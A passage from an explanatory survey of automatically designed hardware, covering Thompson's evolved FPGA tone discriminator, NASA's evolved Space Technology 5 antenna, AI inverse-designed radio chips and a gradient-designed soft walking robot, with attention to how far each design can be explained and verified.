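- measure its power consumption, which rises when voltages inside the chip are changing
- listen for its electromagnetic emissions with a radio receiver
- study the ancestors in which the behaviour first appeared
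- compare related circuits in the final population.

They first treated the cells as ordinary logic gates and drew the circuit as a logic diagram. It had three parts, which they called A, B and C. A and B contained feedback loops of a kind that digital designers forbid, so the diagram could not fully explain the circuit. However, the diagram turned out to be reliable whenever the input was high.

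This happens because a certain value on one input fixes the output of some gates, whatever their other inputs are. An OR gate, for example, outputs 1 whenever any input is 1. In this circuit, a high input fixed the outputs of a series of such gates, one after another, which broke every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, both parts reached fixed values and stayed there until the input fell.

Part C was a loop that supplied the circuit's output. While the input was high, C fed its output back to itself after about 9 nanoseconds, with an even number of inversions, so it could hold its value.

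The next step was to watch the output while varying the input. The output changed only when the input fell from high to low. The circuit responded even to a single pulse, although it had never been tested on one during evolution. After a short pulse the output went high, and after a long one it went low, in both cases within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. The length of the low gaps between pulses made no difference, and 200 nanoseconds of low input on each side of a pulse was enough.

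Thompson's earlier measurements suggest roughly where the boundary lay. With continuous tones, the output was steady at 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, and it alternated between the two voltages at frequencies in between. These frequencies correspond to pulses of about 110 and 310 microseconds. The circuit was therefore sorting pulses by length just after each one ended, yet according to the logic diagram, nothing inside it had changed since the first 20 nanoseconds of the pulse.

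### Looking for a hidden timer

The obvious suspicion was that some activity continued undetected, and an earlier circuit of Thompson's made this plausible. According to Layzell, that circuit was a slow oscillator, evolved in simulation, which combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency to produce a 4 kHz output from gates with delays of about a nanosecond. Oscillations at 50.000 and 50.004 MHz, for example, drift in and out of step 4,000 times a second, and this slow beat can serve as a timer.

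Thompson and Layzell found no sign of activity in the tone discriminator's loops during a pulse, when its power consumption dropped to the resting level. They routed internal signals to the chip's outer pins, one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still told the pulses apart, and none showed any activity. A very brief glitch could have been circulating without reaching the pins, so they built a detector for such glitches from two spare cells, and it detected none.

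They then simulated the circuit with PSPICE, a standard electronics program, and tried many different delays and stray capacitances. The simulated circuit never distinguished between the tones, although the simulation did confirm that everything settled within tens of nanoseconds of the start of a pulse. They rebuilt the circuit from separate chips, copying the way the FPGA makes its gates and the relative delays between them, but that version did not work either.

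Slightly wrong delays could have caused both failures, but the circuit's ancestry pointed to a physical effect as well. Thompson and Layzell went back to the first circuit in the run that had responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two speeds depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed, even though the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had only changed details such as where a cell took an input that its logic function did not use. Such a change does not affect the circuit's logic, so the difference must have come from something physical that the diagram leaves out.

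Similar two-speed oscillations turned up inside part A of the final circuit. This allowed Thompson and Layzell to put together most of the mechanism:

1. The input rises, and within 20 nanoseconds A and B are frozen.
2. While the input stays high, some physical property of the chip slowly changes.
3. The input falls and releases the loops in A, which start to oscillate in a way that depends on how far this property has changed.
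4. B and C use the difference in A's first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation to produce a steady high or low output.

They could reproduce the fourth step in simulation. It depended on the delays in the connections from A to B and C, which explained why the grey cells mattered, since they all lay on or beside those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells fine-tuned a few sensitive delays, which fits Thompson's finding that most grey cells had small effects.

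Thompson and Layzell could not explain the second step. They ruled out circulating signals, heat produced by the circuit itself, and metastability, in which a gate lingers between 0 and 1. They guessed that a parasitic capacitance, a structure in the chip that stores charge without being designed to, slowly charged or drained during the pulse, but they could not confirm this.

Thompson and Layzell could still answer most of the question about reliability. Every high pulse resets the whole circuit to the same logic state, which happens at least 1,000 times a second with these tones. A disturbance in the loops therefore cannot build up over hours or days, so they judged long-term faults of this kind highly unlikely. The reset would not protect the circuit from slow ageing of the silicon, though, because the unexplained timing depends on the silicon.

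### Heat, cold and other chips

In Thompson's tests, the circuit was less sensitive to temperature than Lehman and colleagues suggest when they write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. During evolution the chip's case was at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that whole range. Thompson also tested it outside the range, heating the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooling it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. The output for the high tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time in the heat, and the output for the low tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts in the cold.

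Heating the circuit raised the frequency boundary between the tones, and cooling lowered it. A stored charge would produce the same effect, because charge leaks faster from warm silicon, but other physical processes also speed up with heat. The circuit's performance worsened gradually over a narrow range of temperatures, whereas an ordinary digital circuit works unchanged over a much wider range and then fails suddenly.

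The circuit also depended on the piece of silicon where it had evolved. It performed worse on another chip of the same model, and when Thompson moved it to a different corner of the original chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new corner, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back, its best member performed worse, but another member worked perfectly. Small differences between individuals that had hardly mattered in one corner allowed some of them to work well in the other.

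### Evolving for more than one chip

Thompson's remedy was to test each candidate under many conditions, since the evolved circuit had worked at every temperature it was exposed to during evolution. He planned to use about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages.

Gordon and Bentley describe Thompson's first attempt to evolve a more robust circuit, which used five chips. Thompson listed the conditions that affected the circuit, including temperature, power supply, variations in manufacture and position on the chip, and kept the five chips at the limits of the conditions he wanted it to tolerate. He then continued evolution from the final population of the original experiment. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases.

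In 2000 Thompson and Layzell published a more successful version, which *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos* (Silva and Floriano, 2009) describes in detail. Every candidate ran on four XC6216 chips that differed in manufacturer, temperature and power supply. Its fitness was the lowest of its four scores, so it had to work well on every chip to score well. The formula also penalized outputs that flickered. This time the circuits had access to a 6 MHz clock, which ticks 300 times during a 50-microsecond pulse, but each cell could use or ignore it.

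The resulting circuit worked on all four chips. It kept working at −50°C and ran for 24 hours without an error, although it needed a few cycles of a new tone before its output changed. It also worked in a purely digital simulation of perfect gates with fixed delays, so it could not have depended on an unknown property of the silicon.

This circuit was also easier to explain. Its core was a three-cell oscillator that flipped an odd number of times in each input cycle for one tone, ending in the opposite state, and returned to its starting state for the other. On its own, the core would have given an alternating output for the first tone and a constant output for the second, so the remaining cells used delays to make both outputs steady. Silva and Floriano still say the circuit is not completely understood. The experiment added the clock and the varied testing at the same time, so it does not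 show how much each contributed to making the circuit robust or easier to explain.

In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson, applied the same idea to a chip on which evolution could wire up individual transistors. They evolved circuits that steered a small robot by camera, and in some runs they required a circuit to work in several areas of the chip. They also evolved circuits that recognised spoken commands, so something like the scene in Davidson's article did eventually appear in a scientific paper.

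### The experiment on modern chips

Soon after Thompson's experiment, Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series. Manufacturers stopped publishing what each configuration bit did and began to encrypt the configuration files, which made it impractical to evolve circuits at this level. The work became possible again after two programmers, Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser, deciphered the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

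Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used 96 of an FPGA's logic blocks without a clock. They first checked how much supposedly identical chips differ by loading the same hand-made oscillator onto four of them at the same room temperature. The frequencies ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of almost 6%.

Their first evolved circuits only had to make the output voltage swing as much as possible, and the scores rose over 100 generations. The second task was to produce pulses at a chosen rate, as in one of Thompson's earlier experiments. Fitness was 1 divided by the difference between the target and the number of pulses counted in one second. The best score climbed to 0.25 by generation 70 and then jumped to its maximum of 1 within five generations, but with this formula, that jump means only that the error fell from four pulses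 to one.

The winning oscillator's pulses came at irregular intervals, and its rate wandered by as much as 100 pulses a second from the target. The fitness function could not detect this flaw because it counted pulses over a single second and did not measure their spacing. Whitley and colleagues suggest that the short test or the steep formula may have caused the flaw, or that slow oscillators may be harder to evolve on modern chips, which have smaller components.

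The oscillator was far more fragile than Thompson's discriminator. Whitley and colleagues loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz, on the third. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to 0 volts. When they refrigerated the chip at 7°C, the circuit took several minutes to start. In both cases it resumed its usual behaviour once the chip returned to its normal temperature. The oscillator clearly still depended on its individual chip, but comparing two circuits that do different jobs on different chips cannot show whether modern chips make evolved circuits more fragile in general.

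Whitley and colleagues were still trying to evolve a tone discriminator when they published. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) succeeded a year later, also on an iCE40. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* describes how they mapped the layout of Thompson's chip onto the iCE40 and repeated his experiment. Their system could reconfigure the chip over 130 times as fast as previous approaches.

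*Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) lets evolution change only the logic function at each node of an unclocked network. The network runs on a low-cost board with a Xilinx Zynq chip, part of which lets software change these functions directly. Without this feature, each change would require compiling a new configuration, which used to take hours or days.

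## Antennas and radio chips in shapes engineers did not foresee

Thompson's tone-sorting circuit depended on a property of its silicon that no simulation captured. Antennas are easier to predict, because Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, determine how metal of any shape will radiate. Engineers can calculate how well a strange antenna should work, then build and measure it, even if nobody can explain its shape. NASA accepted an evolved antenna on this basis and flew it in 2006. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere have since used automated search to design the metal patterns on radio chips, with equally odd results.

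### A bent wire for three satellites

Space Technology 5 was a NASA mission to try out new technology on three small satellites while they studied the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Each satellite was about half a metre across, weighed 25 kg and carried two antennas, one on top and one underneath. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, list the main requirements for each antenna:

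| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Frequencies | Transmit at 8,470 MHz, receive at 7,209 MHz |
| Gain | At least 0 dBic in every direction between 40° and 80° from the vertical axis |
| Voltage standing wave ratio | Below 1.2 when transmitting, below 1.5 when receiving |
| Size | Less than 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across |
| Mass | Less than 165 g |

Gain measures how strongly an antenna radiates in a given direction. A gain of 0 dBic matches an ideal antenna that radiates circularly polarised waves equally in all directions. The electric field of these waves rotates as they travel. The voltage standing wave ratio, or VSWR, shows how much power reflects back from the antenna into its cable. A ratio of 1 means none does, and the limits of 1.2 and 1.5 allow about 0.8% and 4% of the power to be reflected.

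The team ran two evolutionary algorithms with different encodings. One stored the coordinates of each bend in the wire, so an arm with four segments needed 12 numbers. The other stored a small program in a language modelled on Logo, a children's programming language for steering a "turtle" that draws lines. A "forward" command added a straight wire of a given length, and three other commands turned the drawing direction about the x, y or z axis. Every program started at the top of a vertical feed wire 0.4 cm long. If a program turned the drawing direction 60° about the x axis and went forward 1 cm, the wire ended 0.9 cm above the base and 0.87 cm to one side. Programs could also branch, which made the wire fork. The software then made three copies of the arm and spaced the four arms 90° apart around the feed wire.

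A turn affects everything drawn after it, so one mutation near the start of a program could move most of an arm.

### Scoring the wire

For the branching antennas, the fitness function multiplied three terms, and lower scores were better:

F = VSWR term × gain term × outlier term

The VSWR term was the product of two adjusted ratios. The software took the transmit ratio and added twice any excess over 1.15, then took the receive ratio and added twice any excess over 1.25. It counted any ratio below 1.1 as 1.1, so a perfect match earned no extra credit. An antenna exactly at the limits of 1.2 for transmit and 1.5 for receive got (1.2 + 0.1) × (1.5 + 0.5) = 2.6, while the best possible value was 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Selection therefore favoured designs well inside the limits.

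The other two terms, for gain and outliers, both started at 1 and depended on the antenna's gain in about 800 directions. The gain term rose by 0.1 for each decibel the gain fell below 0.5 dBic in any direction. The outlier term rose by 0.1 for each direction in which the gain was below about 0 dBic. A gain of −0.5 dBic in ten directions would raise both terms from 1 to 2, quadrupling the score.

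The gain terms also prevented designs from scoring well on VSWR alone. A resistor that turns all its power into heat, for example, reflects nothing, so it has an excellent VSWR, but it hardly radiates.

Lohn and colleagues aimed for a gain of 0.5 dBic instead of the required 0 to leave room for errors in the simulation. They also guarded against manufacturing errors by scoring each design several times, with small random changes to its joint angles and wire radii, and keeping the worst score. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

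The team simulated the antennas with the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, a standard program that divides a wire into short segments and solves for the current in each one, accounting for the effect of the others. Adding up the waves from these currents gives the gain in any direction. To save time, they modeled each antenna on an infinite metal plane. They then checked good designs on a plate the size and shape of the satellite's top.

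The best branching antenna, ST5-3-10, looked like a tangle of bent twigs, and Lohn and colleagues thought that an expert would probably not have designed it. Its genotype, the program that built it, was also hard to read because it contained sequences of up to a dozen turns, although two are enough to point a wire in any direction. In a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the antenna met the gain requirement, but its measured VSWR was slightly too high, which the team attributed to a mismatch with the test equipment.

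### A new orbit and a new antenna

While ST5-3-10 was going through its flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic in directions within 40° of vertical. Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that no antenna with four identical arms could do this, whatever the shape of the arms, because the symmetry makes their waves cancel directly overhead.

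The team therefore changed the encoding to allow only one arm. They also ruled out branches, which had been hard to make precisely. The satellite would spin about 40 times a minute, so they replaced the outlier term with one that rewarded an even signal all the way round.

The new gain term gave each angle its own target and weight. At 60° from vertical, the target was 2 dBic. A gain of 1 dBic added a penalty of 1, while a gain of −1 dBic added a penalty of 5, because each decibel below zero counted three times. At the receive frequency, the same shortfall directly overhead counted a tenth as much.

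Within a month, the team had evolved and built a new antenna, ST5-33-142-7. SpaceRef's *'Borg' Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna* reports that it could fit in a space 2.5 cm across, and that the initial design took about ten hours of computing and involved examining millions of candidates. The antenna passed its chamber tests and became the first computer-evolved hardware in space when NASA launched it on the three satellites on 22 March 2006. Linden and colleagues report that the spacecraft operated successfully throughout the mission.

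### How it compared with a conventional antenna

NASA had also hired a team at New Mexico State University to design an antenna by conventional methods. The team produced a quadrifilar helix, made of four wires wound in a spiral. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) reports that both of the first evolved antennas outperformed it.

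The two teams had different targets, however. The mission managers had also issued a "desired" pattern, with the strongest signal close to the horizon, and were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to that pattern than to the formal requirement. The helix was such an antenna, while the evolutionary search did not use the desired pattern. The evolved antennas therefore met the formal requirement better, but this alone does not show that they were better for every purpose.

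Linden and colleagues later compared pairs of antennas on a model of the satellite. Efficiency, which normally means the share of the supplied power that an antenna radiates, was 38% with two helices, 80% with one helix and one evolved antenna, and 93% with two evolved antennas. According to a note in the bibliography entry for Hornby and colleagues, NASA flew both kinds, so the 80% figure is probably closest to the arrangement in orbit. Linden and colleagues do not say whether the contractor could have redesigned the helix for the new orbit, which matters for a fair comparison of the methods.

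The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. It also needed no phasing circuit, the electronics that feed the helix's wires at the right moments, so it had fewer parts that could fail.

### What the engineers could check

The engineers could check the antenna without knowing the reason for each bend in the wire. They could measure its radiation pattern, reflected power and efficiency, simulate small manufacturing errors, and put the finished part through the same flight tests as any other antenna.

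Measurement works particularly well for a wire antenna because the wire has no memory, so its response to a given frequency stays the same unless its shape or surroundings change. Thompson's circuit did have a kind of memory, so testing it for a few seconds could not rule out faults. The antenna was also smaller than the 3.5 cm wavelength it transmitted, so its pattern could not change much between neighbouring directions, and measurements every few degrees would miss very little. The satellite's body was 13 to 15 wavelengths wide and could add finer ripples to the pattern, which is a good reason to measure the antenna on a full model of the satellite.

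The engineers cannot tell from the measurements which bends matter. If a technician accidentally bent one segment by 20°, the engineers would have to simulate or measure the antenna again to find out whether it still worked.

### Radio chips made of pixels

Radio chips contain metal structures that filter signals, carry them between transistors and pass them to an antenna. At tens of gigahertz, the wavelength is a centimetre or less, so the exact shape of each structure affects the signal. Engineers usually start with a familiar shape, such as a spiral, and adjust its dimensions. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads a chip design group at Princeton, told Electronics For You in 2026 that people had long considered this work a "dark art" because small changes in layout can have dramatic effects.

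In 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues published an alternative in *Nature Communications*. Their method is a form of inverse design, which starts from the desired behaviour and searches for a shape that produces it. *End-to-End Neural Modeling of EM Response and Design Performance* (2026) describes the method's main component as a neural network that predicts how signals pass through a given layout.

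In a companion paper from the same year, *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta used a genetic algorithm, a common type of evolutionary algorithm, to design antennas instead of chips. Each candidate was a grid of 12 by 12 square pixels. If each pixel either has metal or does not, there are 2^144 possible patterns, or about 2 × 10^43.

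Accurate electromagnetic simulation was too slow to run on every candidate, so the team trained a neural network to approximate it. The network took the grid, with two ports where signals could enter, and predicted how much signal would reflect from each port and how much would leak between them, at 81 frequencies from 20 to 40 GHz. The team trained it first on 300,000 fast simulations, then on 128,000 accurate ones.

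The genetic algorithm worked with about 4,000 patterns at a time. The network could assess them all in less than a second, and 100 generations took about two minutes. Those generations involved up to 400,000 assessments, almost as many as the 428,000 simulations used to train the network. The network would therefore save little computing for a single antenna, but the team could reuse it for any number of designs.

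One of the resulting antennas worked at both 28.3 and 30.3 GHz. Another accepted signals at both ports at 27.5 GHz, with more than 15 decibels of isolation between them, so less than about 3% of the power leaked across.

### When the neural network is wrong

Karahan and colleagues tested the network on patterns outside its training data, and most of its predictions were close to the simulated values. Its predictions may be less accurate for the winner of a search, because the search can favour patterns that the network overrates, as happened with the simulated gaits of Mouret and colleagues. The team had also cut off the training data at −20 decibels, so the network could not distinguish a port that reflected 1% of the power from one that reflected almost nothing.

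A simple safeguard is to run an accurate simulation of the winning design before building it. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) uses the simulator earlier, during the design process. The neural network suggests a direction for changing the layout, then the method tests possible edits in the simulator and selects the best one.

In Electronics For You's *AI-Driven Design of Advanced Wireless Chips*, Sengupta explains that the AI produces flawed layouts as well as efficient ones, sometimes with elements that do not work as intended, so people still have to check them.

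### What the chips achieved

The Princeton group has built and measured amplifiers designed in this way. One, described in *Deep-learning-based inverse-designed millimeter-wave passives and power amplifiers* (2023), handled several gigabits of data per second and could transmit on more than one band at once. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites a later project in which the group used reinforcement learning to design amplifiers for frequencies between 30 and 120 GHz.

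By 2026 the group had also trained a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce a layout directly from a specification. According to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Sengupta in *IEEE Spectrum*, the model takes about six minutes to produce a layout ready to manufacture, and prototypes designed by the group's AI beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a $10 million project with government and industry, led by Sengupta, to automate more of the work.

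Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi, at the University of Southern California, get similar-looking chips without a neural network. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, describes their method, which is close to the simplest possible evolutionary algorithm. The program starts with a familiar shape such as a spiral, adds or removes metal at a random pixel, and runs a full simulation. It keeps the change if the circuit improves and undoes it otherwise. Because the search makes one small change at a time, it can miss a better layout that is very different from the current one, as gradient-based design can, although Gruet writes that it ends with the best possible design.

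Chenna's designs use up to seven layers of metal, whereas the earlier Princeton work used one. A single component has about 10^324 possible layouts, which corresponds to just under 1,100 pixels. Chenna calculated that producing enough training data for a neural network would take decades. A commercial factory has made the chips, and the power amplifiers were more than 30% efficient. In a low-noise amplifier, which strengthens faint incoming signals, each stage looked wrong by textbook standards, but the stages worked well together.

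An odd shape does not guarantee good performance. Hackaday's *Bruteforcing Accidental Antenna Designs* (2026) describes how Janne, a hobbyist with almost no experience of antennas, used automated search to design antennas for circuit boards. They looked strange and did not perform very well, roughly as the simulation had predicted. One reader suspected that the antennas were mostly turning power into heat, although the score used in the search penalized low radiation efficiency.

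### Where the strangeness comes from

These designs obey the known laws of physics. The simulators that guided the searches or trained the neural networks use Maxwell's equations, and the measured antennas behaved much as those equations predicted. But the designs lack familiar patterns, such as a coil or a straight line, that an engineer could recognise and connect with a purpose.

Many of these unexpected shapes seem to come from the encoding. Genetic algorithms, diffusion models and random pixel changes all produce layouts that resemble QR codes when they can place metal freely on a grid. Evolution can also produce an orderly antenna if the encoding requires one. Linden and colleagues evolved a second antenna for a NASA communications satellite, but let the search vary only the number, size and spacing of crossed wires along a central line. The search produced a version of the Yagi antenna,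 a standard type, that exceeded the specification in simulation.

Sengupta gives a different reason why people cannot understand the chips. According to Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, he says a chip has more possible configurations than there are atoms in the universe, which is more complexity than a person can grasp. That explains why nobody can examine every layout, but it does not show that any particular layout is beyond understanding, because the possible layouts include plain spirals and straight lines. Perhaps more importantly, he also says that engineers build a chip from separate parts, while the AI treats it as a single object. A piece of metal in the finished layout therefore need not have a function of its own.

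### Predicting performance without explaining the shape

Hashemi has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years and says he cannot explain why his student's layouts are better than his own. Yet the simulator can calculate the currents and fields throughout each layout, which is enough to predict how well it will work. These calculations fully describe the physics of one layout, but they are not a method for designing the next one.

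The change of orbit for Space Technology 5 shows how it helps to know why a design fails. A simulator could have shown that ST5-3-10, and each other four-armed antenna the engineers tested, had almost no signal overhead, but not that all such antennas would fail. Because the engineers knew that the symmetry caused the problem, they could reject every such antenna at once and change the encoding. Otherwise, they might have spent the month searching for a working four-armed antenna that did not exist.

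There may be no interesting reason why the search produced a particular shape. The first round of evolution for Space Technology 5 produced two different antennas, one branching and one not, that were both good enough to build and test. The requirements did not determine a single best shape. The result depended on the encoding, the random mutations and when the search stopped, so some bends may be there only because they did no harm.

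Chenna's method could help separate the useful details from the accidental ones. Each time the program changes a pixel and runs the simulation, it measures how much that pixel matters to the current layout. A record of the changes rejected near the end of a run would show which pixels the finished chip depends on, though engineers would still have to work out what those pixels do together.

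## A soft walking robot whose holes were not understood

In October 2023, researchers at Northwestern University, MIT and the University of Vermont published a walking robot that a program on a laptop had designed in 26 seconds. It was a small block of silicone rubber with three legs, fins along its back and many holes. In Northwestern Engineering's *Instant Evolution*, Sam Kriegman, the Northwestern engineer who led the work, said, "We don't really know what these holes do." This robot should be easier to explain than the radio chips or Thompson's circuit, because it has no sensors or brain and anyone can test what a hole does by filling it in and seeing what changes.

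### Sixty-four holes and nine revisions

Matthews and colleagues started with a simulated rectangle, 20 cm long and 14 cm high, made of up to 2,816 particles. A program placed 64 round voids and 64 round muscle patches in it at random. The voids had an average radius of 0.91 cm and would have covered about 60% of the body if none had overlapped. The muscles all swelled and shrank in unison, about six times a second.

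In the forward pass, the program simulated the robot for about one second, in 1,024 steps, and scored it by its average forward velocity. At each step it calculated the forces from the muscles, the stretched material, gravity, friction and collisions.

The backward pass could trace the score back to each void because the voids had soft edges. A particle inside a void kept some of its mass, according to the formula:

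particle mass = 1 kg × (distance from the void's centre ÷ the void's radius)²

A particle's stiffness fell in proportion to its mass, and the program deleted any particle lighter than 0.1 kg. In a void with a radius of 1 cm, a particle 0.5 cm from the centre has a mass of 0.25 kg. If the void moves 0.1 cm away, the mass rises to 0.36 kg. Small movements of a void therefore change the masses by small, predictable amounts. If voids had sharp edges, most small movements would change nothing, and the program would have no gradient to follow.

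The effect of moving a void is a sum over the particles inside it:

change in speed per cm of movement = sum of (change in speed per kg of particle mass) × (change in particle mass per cm of movement)

The program calculated the first factor by tracing the score back through the simulation, and the second from the mass formula. The first factor includes the effect of the matching change in stiffness. If extra mass at a particle would have made the robot faster, its contribution favors moving the void away from that particle. The program did the same calculation for each void's radius and each muscle's position, changed all these values at once, and simulated the new design. It repeated this nine times.

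### Instant evolution without evolution

The program used gradient-based design, although Kriegman called the process "instant evolution" and the press release used the phrase as its title. The program did not use a population, random mutations or selection, and only the starting layout was random.

In Scientific American's *AI Designs Little Robots in 30 Seconds, and They Keep Sprouting Legs*, Kriegman says the difference is that the algorithm has a way to see whether a mutation would be good or bad, which is a fair description of a gradient. Senior author Josh Bongard gives a more misleading account in a University of Vermont press release, in which the AI considers a bigger muscle, realises that the robot would tip onto its nose, and adjusts a different muscle instead. The program does not compare alternatives like this, and in the main experiment it could not make a muscle bigger because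 the muscles had a fixed radius.

### What shape and muscles each contributed

The first design reached half a body length per second, or about 10 cm in the one-second test. The team repeated the process from 99 other random layouts, and the 100 final designs averaged 0.45 body lengths per second.

Two control experiments separated the effects of shape and muscle. The average was 0.31 when the program could change only the voids and 0.08 when it could move only the muscles. The starting designs hardly moved forward, so these figures are close to the gains from each kind of change. They add up to 0.39, less than the 0.45 the program achieved by changing both. Part of the benefit therefore came from fitting shape and muscles to each other, which makes it harder to say what either contributes in a finished robot.

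The team also compared the method with evolution, but allowed only ten simulations. Evolutionary searches usually start with more than ten random designs, so this one amounted to picking the best of ten random bodies, which barely moved. The comparison does not show what evolution would have produced from the same voids and muscles with thousands of simulations.

### A rubber copy on cornstarch

The team built the first trial's final design at a quarter of its simulated size, 5 cm long and 3.5 cm high. They cast it in two silicone halves, with hollow bladders for muscles, and joined the halves with more silicone. Pulses of air inflated the bladders twice a second.

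The robot walked on a plastic sheet that the team covered in cornstarch to match the friction in the simulator. They added more cornstarch and raked it after every run. The seam between the two halves made the robot veer to one side, so the team placed the robot between two guide rails, although it could also walk without them. They recorded six one-minute runs of this robot and five of a rubber copy of the random starting design. The optimised robot travelled significantly farther.

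According to Scientific American's *Computers Sculpt Hopping Gelatinous Robots*, the built robot still covered only half a body length per minute, 60 times slower than in simulation. Slower pumping explains a factor of about three. The robot also covered only about a twentieth of the predicted distance in each muscle cycle, a far bigger shortfall than that of Mouret and colleagues' four-legged robot. Matthews and colleagues write that the built robot retained the simulated behaviour. It moved in the right direction and beat a random design, but it did not keep the simulated speed.

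The simulation also differed from reality in ways that cornstarch could not fix. Its gravity was 5.4 m/s², a little over half of Earth's. The simulated voids had soft edges, but the holes in the built robot did not, because silicone is either present or absent. By the mass formula, a simulated void removes about half of the mass in its circle, while the hole that replaced it in the built robot removed only about 17%.

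### What the holes do

The robot's holes look random largely because the program scattered all 64 voids at random before the first simulation. The nine revisions only moved them, resized them and eliminated some, although Northwestern Engineering's press release describes the AI punching holes in seemingly random places.

Many of the voids ended up with a clear function. Matthews and colleagues describe how voids moved or merged until they opened gaps between what became the legs. Across the 100 trials, voids tended to move towards the rear or shrink to nothing, while muscles tended to move forwards. This produced a row of legs slanting backwards, each with muscle along its front edge.

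Kriegman hypothesizes that the remaining holes, which are isolated inside the body, reduce weight and make the body flexible enough for the legs to bend. Some may also be left over from earlier designs, since the score did not reward a tidy body and a hole that made little difference to speed could easily survive nine revisions.

Kriegman said the team knew the holes were important because the robot walked worse, or not at all, when they removed them. But Matthews and colleagues report no such test in the paper or its supplement, and their released code does not list one among its demonstrations. The claim may well be true, but nobody else can check how the team filled the holes, how many they filled, or how much speed the robot lost.

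Two published experiments come close to testing whether the robot needs its holes. In one, the team removed voids from the encoding and let the program adjust the mass and stiffness of each particle directly. The resulting robots were much slower, and in 25 trials none lost any particles, even after 50 simulations. This shows that the search needed voids to change the robot's shape, but not that a finished robot needs its holes to walk. In the other, the team varied the number of voids from 8 to 256, and the method beat random sampling every time. A robot therefore does not need dozens of small holes to walk, though the holes in this one could still matter.

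Even a well-documented removal test would not show why the holes matter. Filling every hole makes the body heavier and stiffer, and if it also closes the gaps between the legs, the robot will obviously walk worse. Filling the interior holes one at a time, much as Thompson clamped cells, would show which of them matter. Researchers could also test Kriegman's hypothesis in the simulator by restoring the missing mass without the stiffness, then the stiffness without the mass. If neither change slowed the robot, the hypothesis would be wrong.

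After filling a hole, the team would also need to let the program readjust the muscles. Otherwise, the robot might be slower only because its muscles suited the old body. The team could estimate the effect of slightly shrinking each hole without a new method, by running a backward pass on the finished robot. That estimate would not reliably predict the effect of filling a hole completely.

### Why legs kept appearing

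All 100 final designs moved on legs, usually two or three and sometimes four. The team had not asked for legs, and Kriegman said the AI had rediscovered them. The program measured speed, not energy use, so efficiency cannot explain the result, although press accounts describe legs as the most efficient way to move on land.

A better explanation may be that the gaps on either side of a leg give it room to bend. The muscles mainly pushed up and down. When a muscle along the front of a leg swells, the front edge becomes longer than the back edge, so the leg should bend backwards and push the body forwards. This would also explain why no legs appeared in the control experiment, where the muscles were fixed and the program could not line them up with the gaps.

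Matthews and colleagues point out that the search could have produced crawling instead. Their set-up probably made this less likely, because a crawling wave usually needs different parts of the body to contract at different times, and these muscles all worked in unison. Crawling is still possible, however. Wang (2025), in *Co-design of materials, structures and stimuli for magnetic soft robots*, used gradients to design simulated rubber robots containing magnetic particles. A single magnetic field acted on the whole body at once, but each section had its own direction of magnetisation, so thin strips crawled like caterpillars, with a hump travelling from tail to head.

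Wang fixed the shape of the thin strips but let the program remove material from two thicker blocks, and both blocks developed two limbs. This is independent evidence that a gradient search can produce legs when nobody has specified them, although Wang had expected the thicker robots to walk.

*Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024) combined the two kinds of search, using evolution for the bodies and gradients for their controllers. Robots on flat ground often had three or four legs, while those on rugged ground often had two. Legs may be a common solution for moving over land, but their number depends on details such as the terrain. One robot can't explain why automated searches so often arrive at forms that resemble living things.

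### Where the unfamiliar look comes from

Like the radio chips that a diffusion model laid out, the robot got its strange look without evolutionary search. In MIT CSAIL's *Creating robots from scratch with AI*, Andrew Spielberg, another of the robot's designers, said he wanted to see how much of a robot's form a computer could design with as little human input as possible. A search of any kind that starts with few assumptions about form has nothing steering it toward symmetry, smooth outlines or the shapes of familiar animals.

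The researchers' setup still influenced the result. The robot's flat face is probably left over from the starting rectangle, which Matthews and colleagues say biased the search towards brick-like bodies. In other runs, they reduced this bias by rewarding rounder outlines, or by starting with circles, triangles and stars. The fins may be what remained when voids opened through the top edge, just as legs formed at the bottom.

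### Later soft robots with clearer explanations

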